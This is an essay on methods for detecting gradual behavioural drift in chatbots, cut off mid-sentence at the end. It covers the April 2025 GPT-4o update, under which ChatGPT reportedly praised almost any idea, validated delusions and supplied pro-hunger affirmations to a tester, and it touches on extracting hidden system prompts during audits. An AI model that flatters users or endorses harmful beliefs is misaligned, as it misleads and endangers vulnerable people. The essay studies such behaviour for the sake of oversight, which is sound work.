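- In a public post, a user shares a screenshot or a comment on social media. Posts can appear within hours of a change, but they often leave out the earlier messages or custom instructions that led to an answer.

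Surveys often use scales, which are sets of questions that researchers have already tested on many people. Mitchell and colleagues list recent scales for compulsive chatbot use and unhealthy emotional attachment to a chatbot. They also describe trials of three to twelve weeks in which participants used a chatbot and answered such questions at intervals. These scales measure the user's condition rather than the chatbot's behavior. The woman with the bakery plan could report more loneliness in July than in January even if the chatbot had not changed.

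Survey results are comparable over time only if the wording of the question stays the same. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots, a substantial increase since the summer of 2024. But before 2026, Pew instead asked whether people had ever used a chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, so the new wording may account for part of the difference. Researchers who need to change a question can measure the effect of the new wording by giving half the sample the old version for one more round.

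### Why reports can double when behavior stays the same

The number of people who report a problem is

*reports = users × share affected × share who notice × share who report*

where "share who notice" means the share of affected users, and "share who report" means the share of those who noticed. The figures below are invented.

| | Users | Affected | Notice | Report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
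| January | 1,000,000 | 2% | 25% | 1% | 50 |
| July, if the number of users doubles | 2,000,000 | 2% | 25% | 1% | 100 |
| July, after news coverage of the problem | 1,250,000 | 2% | 32% | 1.25% | 100 |
| July, if the chatbot gets worse but users adapt | 1,000,000 | 4% | 12.5% | 1% | 50 |

Reports double in the second and third rows even though the chatbot affects the same share of users. In the third row, no single term rises by more than 28 percent, so the cause would be easy to miss. In the last row, the problem becomes twice as common, but the number of reports doesn't change.

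Dividing the number of reports by the number of users corrects only for changes in the number of users. A repeated survey of a fixed group does better, because the researchers know how many people they asked and don't have to wait for anyone to complain. If everyone answers, the share who mention the problem is the share affected multiplied by the share of those affected who notice. Diaries can increase the share who notice, but if people become more attentive as the study goes on, the increase may look like drift in the chatbot's behavior.

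The formula also assumes that each affected person produces at most one report and that every reported problem occurred. Either assumption could be wrong, since a mother and sister may both write about the same person, and a user who has read about flattery may mistake ordinary politeness for it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the update that made ChatGPT conspicuously flattering. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared while the company was withdrawing the update, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* gave a fuller explanation on May 2, 2025.

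OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, scores that make some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

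The company had three kinds of evidence before the release:

- Its offline tests, which it runs without real users, generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

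OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from the trial users, a decision it later called wrong.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | It completed the release |
| Sunday, April 27 | It concluded that the behavior was not acceptable and changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the problem |
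| Monday, April 28 | It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Users complained that ChatGPT praised almost any idea. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), it also supported delusions and destructive plans. Some of these reports came from deliberate tests. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. Such a test shows how the chatbot would respond, but not how often it responded that way to users who had eating disorders.

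Within a short time, therefore, users had favored the new version in ratings and trials and condemned it in public complaints. One likely reason is that a rating usually concerns a single answer, and one compliment can be pleasant even if constant compliments are not. In its first account, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. Ratings can also hide failures, as they did in the MonitrLLM study.

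The number of users also helped, since about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. If the update had reached all of them, one in 100 had noticed, and one in 1,000 of those had complained, there would have been 5,000 complaints. At those rates, a chatbot with 50,000 users would probably have received none.

Users reported a change that a regular audit could have missed. Researchers testing every Wednesday would have tested the old version on both April 23 and April 30. But users couldn't tell what had caused the change. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. The system prompt fix then changed the product again but not the model. Even OpenAI offered only an early assessment of the cause. Restoring the older version also did not make ChatGPT free of flattery, since Kirgis and colleagues found in a later audit that ChatGPT-4o was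 much more sycophantic than ChatGPT-5.

### Changes too slow to notice

Users could compare ChatGPT's answers that weekend with those from a few days earlier. A slow change offers no such contrast, because people may get used to each month's behavior.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a user expects a certain rate of flattery, and each month her expectation moves a fraction *k* of the way toward the rate she actually experiences. If the true rate rises by *d* points a month, the gap between experience and expectation approaches

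*gap = d / k*

If *d* is 1 point and *k* is one half, the gap never exceeds 2 points. A user who notices only gaps of 5 points or more would miss a 12-point rise spread over a year but notice the same rise if it happened overnight. Nobody has measured *k* for chatbot users, and someone who clearly remembers the old behavior may not adapt at all.

*LLMs as Oracles* provides indirect evidence that people miss gradual change, although the change it covers is in how they use chatbots. The study looked at how often people treat a chatbot as an oracle, asking it to judge or decide a personal matter for them instead of asking for help thinking it through. Among the 52 donors' personal questions, the odds of such a question rose by 40 percent a year within the same person's history, which would raise a share of 50 percent to 58 percent in a year. 35 of the donors expressed surprise when they saw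 an analysis of their own histories. But some were surprised by how much they relied on the chatbot, so the figure doesn't show how many had missed the trend.

Asking people whether a chatbot has become more flattering is therefore a weak test for slow drift. Researchers could instead show them two undated answers to the same question, one saved in January and one in July, and ask which is more flattering. This doesn't rely on memory, and people who have got used to the July style can still compare the two.

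### How well self-reports match records

Most research on the accuracy of self-reports concerns phones and social media. *Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 66 comparisons from 44 studies, covering 52,007 participants. The correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38 (95 percent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.42), so differences in logged use accounted for only about 14 percent of the variation in reported use. Questionnaires about problematic use correlated even more weakly with the logs, at 0.25.

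The researchers also compared group averages and found that only 3 of 49 average self-reports were within 5 percent of the logged average. Of the others, 23 were too high and 23 too low, so no standard correction would fix them. Logs also have errors, such as counting an app running in the background as active use.

A constant error in self-reported use would matter little in a study of change. If someone always reports twice her real use, a doubling of her use will still show up as a doubling. But several studies cited by Parry and colleagues found that accuracy depends on how much people use a device, and one linked accuracy to their well-being. If a chatbot affects people's use or well-being, it may also change the error in their reports.

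Voncken (2025), in *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, made a similar comparison for ChatGPT. It set the survey answers of 24 people beside 24 donated ChatGPT exports. The survey group reported about 2.5 more sessions a week than the exports showed, while the number of sessions on a typical day and their length were similar. The groups differed much more in how they used ChatGPT:

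- "A short paragraph" was the typical message length for 54 percentage points more of the survey group than of the export group.
- "One short sentence" was typical for 42 points fewer.
- The median person in the survey named two kinds of task, compared with four in the exports.

People may remember a carefully written request better than a string of quick follow-ups. However, Voncken recruited through Instagram and one company, and did not link anyone's survey answers to their export, so the two groups may have used ChatGPT differently. Similar group medians also don't show that individuals answered accurately, because the medians could still match if half the people reported too much and half too little.

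Two other studies compared what people said about their AI use with records of it. PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* reports a moderate correlation between how often members of the public thought they used AI and how often they used it according to their browsing data, though the study covered only web use. In *LLMs as Oracles*, participants ranked eight ways of using a chatbot by how often they used each. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent one. Random guessing would produce about six or seven correct answers, so they did better than chance, but not by much.

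Participants also tended to underreport oracle uses. When one of a person's three most common uses was an oracle use, the person ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for other uses. Participants may have understood the categories differently from the language model that labeled their messages, but 92 percent agreed afterward that the analysis reflected their use. A survey could therefore miss a growing reliance on chatbots for decisions, because people underreport that kind of use.

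All four sources tested how well people describe their own use, but not how well they can report the chatbot's behavior, which is what matters for drift. Researchers could test this by asking donors how often their chatbot flattered them in a given month, then comparing the answers with a judge's scores of that month's conversations.

### What only users can supply

Logs often don't show why a user asked for something. If the bakery owner writes "Tell me this will work," she may want an honest forecast or encouragement before a meeting at the bank. A judge who sees only the text can't tell whether an encouraging answer was flattery or what she needed. One participant in *LLMs as Oracles* explained that they tended to let AI make decisions when they were under stress, but preferred to work things out for themselves once life was back to normal. Without this explanation, researchers might attribute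 a rise in requests for decisions to a chatbot update in the same month.

Researchers also need to ask users whether a change was welcome. In the same study, 25 of the 52 participants said they used AI about as much as they wanted, 23 said they used it more than they wanted, and 4 said less. When asked how a chatbot should answer personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance of direction and support for their own judgment, 22 leaned toward help in reaching their own conclusions, and 6 leaned toward being told what to do. A chatbot that became more directive would therefore please some of them and annoy others, so its average satisfaction score might hardly change. Participants gave these answers after seeing their own data, which may have made them more critical of their habits.

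Third, records may not show harm that happens outside the chat. The bakery owner may end a conversation by thanking the chatbot for its advice, then lose her savings six months later. She might never tell the chatbot, but she or her family could report the loss.

### A collection of 185 reports

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed reports that people submitted through the Human Line Project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. This support group also supplied some of the chat logs in the earlier study of 19 people with delusions, so the two samples may overlap. After removing duplicates, empty forms and reports with too little detail, the researchers had 95 reports from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

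Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded the 185 reports and found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 (55 percent). In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Across all the reports, 57 percent described social isolation, 33 percent a relationship breakdown and 17 percent a job loss. Four reports described a death by suicide. Most of this information would be missing or incomplete in a chat history.

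The collection also shows why the share of users who notice a problem can fall as the harm gets worse. The published figures imply that about 60 percent of reports from relatives and others described a loss of insight, meaning the user did not recognize the problem, compared with 22 percent of users' own reports. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in an acute delusional episode may be less able to recognize or report it, though relatives may also write mainly about the most severe cases. A survey of users alone will miss some of the people in the greatest danger.

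The reports can't establish how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. People chose to write to a group for those harmed by AI, and the researchers could not confirm diagnoses. The raters agreed only moderately on whether a report described delusions, with a kappa of 0.52. The form did not cover every outcome, so some harms may have gone unreported.

In the 86 reports that gave a date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025, but this timing is only weak evidence of an update effect. OpenAI released the flattering update in April and extended ChatGPT's memory to past chats the same month. But more people were also using chatbots, and the form opened only in August, when people remembered recent events best. The update lasted less than a week, so it can't directly explain harm that began in the summer, although chats from that week could have influenced later answers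 through the memory feature.

Comparisons between products also have to account for how many people use each one. The table combines the reports with usage figures from Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), a survey from February 2026. The last column shows the number of reports divided by the percentage of American adults who use the product.

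| Chatbot | US adults who use it | Reports | Reports per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 126 | 2.9 |
| Gemini | 24% | 8 | 0.3 |
| Copilot | 17% | 2 | 0.1 |
| Grok | 8% | 5 | 0.6 |
| Claude | 6% | 7 | 1.2 |
| Character.AI | 3% | 15 | 5.0 |

ChatGPT has by far the most reports, but Character.AI has the most relative to its number of adult users. Even the second ranking is unreliable, because thirteen of the 185 reports concerned people under 18, whom Pew's survey of adults doesn't count, and nearly a third came from outside North America or gave no location. The form for relatives also listed ChatGPT and Character.AI as boxes to tick, while anyone reporting Gemini, Copilot, Grok or Claude had to choose "other" and type the name.

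## Consent, privacy, deception and the law

When a relative reports that a chatbot has harmed someone, the person described may never have agreed to the report or known about it. Researchers who use such reports should leave out details that would let a neighbor recognize the family.

Sock-puppet audits depend on false identities. Donated chat histories contain private information about people who never joined the study, and browser extensions record conversations that participants can't foresee when they consent.

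### Fake accounts and computer-fraud law

A sock-puppet audit of a chatbot deceives a company but usually no person. Audits of social media can be more troubling because they can deceive users too. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) describes a study in which 102 fake accounts connected with more than 8,000 Facebook users, who didn't know the accounts were fake. In a chatbot audit, a persona such as a simulated bakery owner normally talks only to software. But OpenAI announced in 2025 that when a user threatens to hurt someone, trained staff review the conversation and may contact the police, so an audit of violent delusions could distract people who handle real emergencies.

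Companies often forbid sock-puppet accounts. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 required accurate information at registration and barred users from extracting output automatically. In the United States, it was long unclear whether breaking such a rule was a crime. In 2016, a news publisher and four academics, including *Auditing Algorithms* co-author Christian Sandvig, challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. Two of the academics wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring websites to test for discrimination. In March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal judge in Washington ruled that merely violating a consumer website's terms of service does not break this law. The judge dismissed the case because the planned research would not be a crime under it.

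That ruling does not bind other courts, but the law has since moved in the same direction. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not violated the Act by misusing a database he was entitled to access. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research or for merely creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing websites. A later administration could withdraw that policy.

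Xiao and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too little attention to fraud law. To prove federal wire fraud, prosecutors must show four things:

- a deception that matters to the victim
- an intent to defraud
- the use of interstate electronic communication
- a scheme that would cost the victim money or property if it succeeded

A false name and life story are deceptive, and sending messages over the internet can satisfy the third condition. The fourth is harder to prove against researchers who pay for their subscriptions. But the Supreme Court has treated confidential business information as property, so a prosecutor might argue that researchers who extracted a hidden system prompt took something of value. An audit that only measures flattery is closer to undercover journalism. A federal appeals court once rejected a fraud claim against undercover television reporters, partly because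 their only scheme was to expose bad practices.

The risk of prosecution for an ordinary drift audit therefore seems low, but legal uncertainty can still stop research. Xiao and colleagues note that if someone could call a project unlawful, universities may press researchers to abandon it, funders may withdraw and publishers may refuse the results. A company can also sue for breach of contract even if no crime occurred. In 2022, a California court found that the data company hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors had created fake profiles.

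The most likely penalty is a ban, which would be especially damaging to a study of drift because researchers can't recreate the history an account built up under earlier versions of the chatbot. Bans may also bias the results. Detection software is likely to catch the accounts that behave most like machines, so the surviving accounts may have different histories from those lost. Researchers should open spare accounts at the start and report how many the provider closed.

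### Protection for good-faith audits

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for AI research, in which companies would promise not to sue or suspend researchers who followed agreed rules. The main argument for this is that a company should not be able to block an audit that might embarrass it. Permission to test only the API would not be enough, because the products can behave differently from the API.

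One objection is that someone seeking dangerous information could pose as a researcher. Large-scale automated use also costs providers money, and some research methods collect other users' data. Another difficulty is who decides which researchers qualify, since a company could favor those it expects to be friendly.

These objections are weaker for drift audits than for many other kinds of research. Invented personas reveal no real user's data, and a weekly conversation about a bakery uses little computing power and involves no dangerous requests. Protection could cover only audits that limit the number of messages and follow a plan approved by an independent body.

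A protected audit also has to stay secret from the provider, which could treat the researchers' accounts differently if it knew which ones they were. An independent body could hold the list of accounts and intervene only when the provider suspends one. The researchers would then have to drop that account, but the others would remain anonymous.

### What a de-identified history reveals

The risks to donors are more personal. Researchers usually remove names and contact details from donated chat histories, but Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how much a language model could still infer about the donors. They used the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, drawn from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's collection.

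The researchers had Llama 3.3, an openly available model, remove messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then guessed each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. The table gives its F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how often its guesses for a group were right with the share of that group's members it found. The percentages are calculated from the published results for each group.

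| | F1, Llama | F1, simpler statistical model | Correct guesses, Llama | Correct if always guessing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 76% | 66% |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 52% | 40% |

The model was good at guessing countries, partly because Brazilians often write in Portuguese and the filter didn't target clues such as local currencies. For gender, the model did only 10 percentage points better than always guessing "male". It correctly identified just half of the women, often because it associated technical questions with men. It placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

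When the model settled on the right country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5 percent of a person's messages, the smallest portion tested. For a donor with 427 messages, the median in this group, that is about 21 messages. Therefore, sharing only a short extract may not hide these traits.

Nobody in the experiment tried to name a donor, and millions of people share the same country, gender and age bracket. The greater danger is that someone could combine such traits with details in the text. Someone who knows the bakery owner's town might recognize her from a refused loan, a sister who works as a nurse and a plan to rent the old post office.

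Before any filtering, the model flagged 34.5 percent of 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. It classed 1.87 percent of the flagged messages, about 8,000, as containing account credentials. Even if many of these labels are wrong, a leak could expose passwords that donors had forgotten typing.

In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined health information from the same donors. They used Llama to label what people had disclosed and did not test whether a model could infer hidden traits. About 21 percent of 179,057 conversations contained personal health information, and 3.6 percent posed a high or extreme privacy risk, for example because they combined a medical condition with a particular hospital. Two researchers checked 200 of the labels and judged 94 percent correct.

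The team also labeled 41 percent of 7,051 saved memories as health disclosures. That figure is misleadingly high, because most of those entries were background facts such as age or occupation, and the model rated 82 percent of all the memories as posing no privacy risk. As in the earlier studies, users had asked for very few of the memories to be saved, so a donor may share notes about her health that she has never read.

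Zaman and Garimella recommend letting other researchers analyze such histories only in a controlled system, under agreements that forbid them to identify or profile donors. This is sensible for drift research because a later team may need the original text to check the scores. Publishing the histories openly would be much harder to justify.

### Other people, crises and payment

The bakery owner can consent to sharing her own messages, but not on her sister's behalf. European data protection law allows researchers to use the sister's data on another basis, such as a task in the public interest. They may not have to notify her if doing so would take disproportionate effort.

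American regulators faced a similar problem after a father read a questionnaire that Virginia Commonwealth University had sent his adult daughter for a study of twins. The questionnaire asked about the health of her relatives, including him. In 2000, federal officials suspended research at the university, partly because its ethics board had not considered whether these relatives were also research subjects.

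Researchers can rarely contact everyone mentioned in a chat history, and doing so might reveal what the donor had written about them. They can instead help donors find and remove conversations about particular people before uploading, and avoid quoting messages word for word. Zaman and Hoque replaced identifying details in their published examples with invented ones, although someone who had seen the chat could still recognize the original wording.

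Researchers also have to decide in advance what to do if a donor's messages suggest a risk of suicide. They may first read a message a year after the donor wrote it, and they may be unable to reach her if her contact details have been removed. Automatic screening can't fully solve the problem. Suppose 100 messages in a million express a real intention to die, and a classifier catches 95 of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will flag about 10,100 messages, and fewer than one in 100 of those will express a real intention to die.

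A reasonable minimum is to give every donor information about crisis services, whether or not a classifier flags their messages. The consent form should also explain whether anyone will read the conversations, how soon, and what the researchers will do if they find a crisis. Researchers who know the participants and read their messages as they arrive have a stronger duty to act, so they need a qualified person on call. Promising monitoring that doesn't happen would be worse than promising none, because a participant might wait for help that never comes.

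Payment compensates donors for their time, but a large sum may persuade someone in financial trouble to share things they would rather keep private. A fixed payment is better than one that rises with the number of conversations, because donors don't lose money by deleting sensitive ones.

Randomly offering people different amounts can help correct for selection bias, but it means paying some donors less for the same data. Researchers could reduce the unfairness by raising everyone's payment to the highest amount after they donate. They couldn't announce this beforehand without weakening the effect of the different offers.

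### Consent to continuous recording

When the bakery owner installs a browser extension in January, she may expect to discuss recipes and rent, but in June she may ask about a divorce. Staged consent addresses this by asking for permission more than once:

1. Before installation, she learns which websites the extension reads and what it copies.
2. Before the first upload, she sees an example of what it has recorded.
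3. Every month or so, she decides whether to continue and can delete recent conversations.
4. If researchers want to collect something new, such as the chatbot's memory page, they ask for separate permission.

Each request gives the participant a real choice but also reminds her that the extension is recording, which may change what she writes. Researchers could make the requests at fixed intervals so that this influence is similar throughout the study.

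A browser extension also creates risks that a single donation does not. It may record other people who use the same computer, and an attacker who took control of the extension could read every page it can access. In December 2024, attackers took over the Chrome extension of the security company Cyberhaven and sent its users a malicious update. Limiting an extension to chatbot websites and removing it automatically when the study ends would reduce the damage from a similar attack.

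A company may try to stop data collection even when its users have consented to it. In 2020, New York University's Ad Observatory project released a browser extension that copied the political ads volunteers saw on Facebook, along with Facebook's explanations of why those ads were shown to them. That October, Facebook demanded that the researchers stop because its terms banned automated collection. In August 2021, it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to Facebook's official advertising data.

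Facebook argued that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to take part, and cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers whose names were already public. A senior official at the commission then wrote that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

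A chatbot provider could not easily make the same argument about advertisers, but it could object that users' chats mention other people. It could also disable the accounts of researchers or volunteers. Participants who depend on a chatbot for work or keep years of conversations there have more to lose than the researchers, so the consent form should mention the risk of losing an account.

### A user's right to her own data

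Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The company normally has one month to answer. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a patient could obtain medical records without giving a reason, even if the purpose was to prepare a lawsuit.

Researchers studying drift could use this right to fill some of the gaps in a standard export. The bakery owner could ask which experiments OpenAI has run on her account and when its memory system changed her stored information. These records arguably count as her personal data, but apparently no one has published a test of whether OpenAI would supply them.

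The European Commission has proposed changes that could weaken this route. In a position paper, the digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that companies could refuse, delay or charge for requests not exclusively related to data protection. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an official opinion supported a clearer definition of abuse but recommended that it depend on abusive intent. Requiring abusive intent would matter to donors, who request their data to help research rather than to protect their privacy.

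### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data directly from the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules.

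It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA's rules cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Ordinary conversations often involve no search, but Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The legal scholar Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, calls the designation defensible but notes that the Act was written for services that spread other people's content, so some rules fit chatbots poorly. The Commission had not published its full decision when Mast commented in early September.

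Researchers will have two routes, but nobody has yet tested either with ChatGPT, so the last row of the table is an inference about drift research.

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Publicly accessible data | Data that is not public |
| Who can apply | Researchers without official vetting, including some at nonprofits | Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted |
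| Where to apply | The company | A national regulator |
| Value for studying drift | Probably small, because most conversations are private | Potentially large, if it covers update dates, A/B tests and memory changes |

Article 40(4) could give outside researchers what they most lack, a record of which chatbot version each group of users received. But applicants must show that their research concerns a "systemic risk" to the EU. A study of whether increasingly flattering chatbots harm users' mental well-being would fit that description better than a general study of changes in tone. Applicants must also first consider whether public data would be enough, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán.

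The process has been slow. According to the European Commission, regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, mostly for social media data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarizes a September talk in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that regulators had approved no applications. But Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote, also in September, that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google. The accounts conflict, but in either case few researchers had obtained data.

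One team applied for TikTok data on October 28, 2025, the day the application system opened, and was refused on February 19, 2026. According to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), the application failed five of seven conditions, including those on independence from commercial interests and data security. Waiting for such data could easily delay a drift study by months, so researchers should start collecting their own in the meantime.

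### What access has meant at Meta and TikTok

Even successful applicants may receive incomplete data. In *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) checked the companies' research APIs, the interfaces approved researchers use to request public posts. They ran one test account on TikTok before the 2024 US election and one on Instagram before the 2025 German election, recorded more than 4,000 posts that the accounts received, and then looked for the same posts through the APIs.

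| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Posts available through the research API | About 75% | About 50% |
| Accompanying data fields available | 17% | 42% |

The percentages for data fields are less certain than those for posts. The Instagram figure comes from a single post, and the TikTok figure from an earlier comparison in 2023. The missing fields appeared to include content warnings and signs that a platform had limited a post's reach. Researchers would need both to study how the platforms handle harmful content.

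Most of Instagram's missing posts were from accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers, which Meta's research tool used to exclude. Meta lowered the minimum to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. In Bekavac and Mayer's sample, the share of posts from eligible accounts would rise from 51 percent with the 25,000 minimum to 98 percent with the 100 minimum. A researcher who didn't know about the changes might conclude that small accounts had suddenly become more active.

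The same could happen with a chatbot. If OpenAI gave researchers only conversations that used web search, and later added other chats, the average level of flattery in the data might change even if ChatGPT's behavior didn't. So researchers should keep a few accounts of their own to check what the official data leaves out.

European regulators have begun to enforce Article 40(12). They found that X had broken it, and the violation accounted for part of a 120 million euro fine. According to Tech Policy Press, one reason for the finding was that X prohibited researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping. This suggests that a company can't use its terms of service to ban all independent collection. The decision doesn't settle whether researchers may operate false accounts on a chatbot, where the conversations are private.

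### The position in the United States

The United States appears to have no federal equivalent of Article 40, so researchers there depend largely on what companies choose to offer. Companies can withdraw that access, as Meta did in 2024 when it closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill senators reintroduced in 2023, would have required large platforms to share data with approved researchers and would have protected some independent data collection from lawsuits.

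Some state laws give people a right to their own data. Californians, for example, can ask large companies for the personal information they hold about them and then donate it. Such data can show a user's questions and history, but may reveal little about which version of the chatbot she received.

American researchers can also apply under the European law because, as Bruns notes, applicants don't have to be based in the EU. But the research must concern risks in the EU, and providers may release features on different dates in different countries. So a team could learn exactly when OpenAI changed ChatGPT for users in Germany and still not know which version its volunteers in Ohio were using.

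## Detecting slow change and finding its cause by combining sources

Outside researchers rarely get version records from a provider, so they have to use their own accounts, donated histories, logs and user reports to work out what changed. Before looking for a cause, they need to establish that the chatbot changed, because a change in formatting, a new judge or a small sample can make stable behavior look like drift.

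### How a change of format can look like a loss of ability

The best-known example is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which used OpenAI's API to compare the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as written and passed the tests fell from 52 to 10 percent.

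The prompt had asked for only code, but the June version added formatting marks that make code look tidy on a web page and stop it from running. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version solved 70 percent of the problems, compared with 52 percent for the March version. GPT-4 had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction. The formatting marks were still a problem for anyone whose software ran GPT-4's answers directly.

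The study's mathematics test caused more confusion. Its first version asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly. When Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested 500 composite numbers for *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that GPT-4's behavior had changed, but that nothing in the study showed a loss of capability.

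Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 composite numbers of their own. The first two rows of the table are calculated from their published results.

| GPT-4's correct answers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composite numbers | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| All numbers, without the instruction to think step by step | 59.6% | 51.0% |

The March version did better on these composites than on Narayanan and Kapoor's, probably because their set left out numbers with small factors, such as even numbers. Accuracy still fell by 33 points overall, but by only about 9 points without an instruction to think step by step. With that instruction, answers averaged 638 characters from the March version and 4 from the June version. Most of the fall therefore came from the June version not following the instruction.

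The study also found that GPT-3.5 changed its answers to 27 percent of 1,506 opinion questions between March and June. To check for randomness, the researchers ran each version twice. Only 2.8 percent of answers changed between runs of the March version, and 7.0 percent between runs of the June version. These repeat runs serve the same purpose as twin accounts in a sock-puppet audit.

A study of flattery could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose a new version stops opening its answers with "What a wonderful idea!" but still endorses the bakery owner's risky loan. Counting compliments would show an improvement, but checking whether the chatbot endorsed the loan would show no change. Researchers should save the full answers so that they can score them both ways.

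### How judge errors affect a trend

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of flattering answers that it labels as flattering. Specificity, *Sp*, is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves unlabeled. If the true rate of flattery is *p*, the measured rate is

*m = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p) = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)p*

When the true rate moves from *p₀* to *p₁* and the judge stays the same, the term *1 − Sp* cancels:

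*m₁ − m₀ = (Se + Sp − 1)(p₁ − p₀)*

The judge's errors therefore shrink the measured change to *Se + Sp − 1* times the true change. With a sensitivity (*Se*) of 0.80 and a specificity (*Sp*) of 0.90, the factor is 0.70, so a true rise from 20 to 25 percent is measured as a rise from 24 to 27.5 percent.

Replacing the judge can change the measured rate even when the true rate stays the same. Suppose the true rate stays at 20 percent, but the new judge's specificity is 0.85. Of every 100 answers, 80 are not flattering, and the new judge wrongly labels 12 of them as flattering, compared with 8 for the old judge. The measured rate rises from 24 to 28 percent. This false rise of 4 points is larger than the 3.5 points the old judge would have recorded for a real rise of 5 points.

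The same error can arise with a single judge if it finds a new model's writing harder to classify than an old model's. People should therefore check a sample of the judge's labels from each period. If they estimate its sensitivity and specificity separately for each one, they can correct the measured rates:

*p = (m + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)*

Real judges can be much less accurate than the one in this example. *When Chatbots Accommodate* used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as its judge. One category covered replies in which a chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere. The judge was usually right when it applied this label, but it found only about a third of such replies. With so few false alarms, the factor is close to the sensitivity, so a true rise of 10 points would appear as a rise of about 3.

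### How many conversations a study needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a rise from 20 to 25 percent between two waves of an audit. They accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of independent conversations they need in each wave is about

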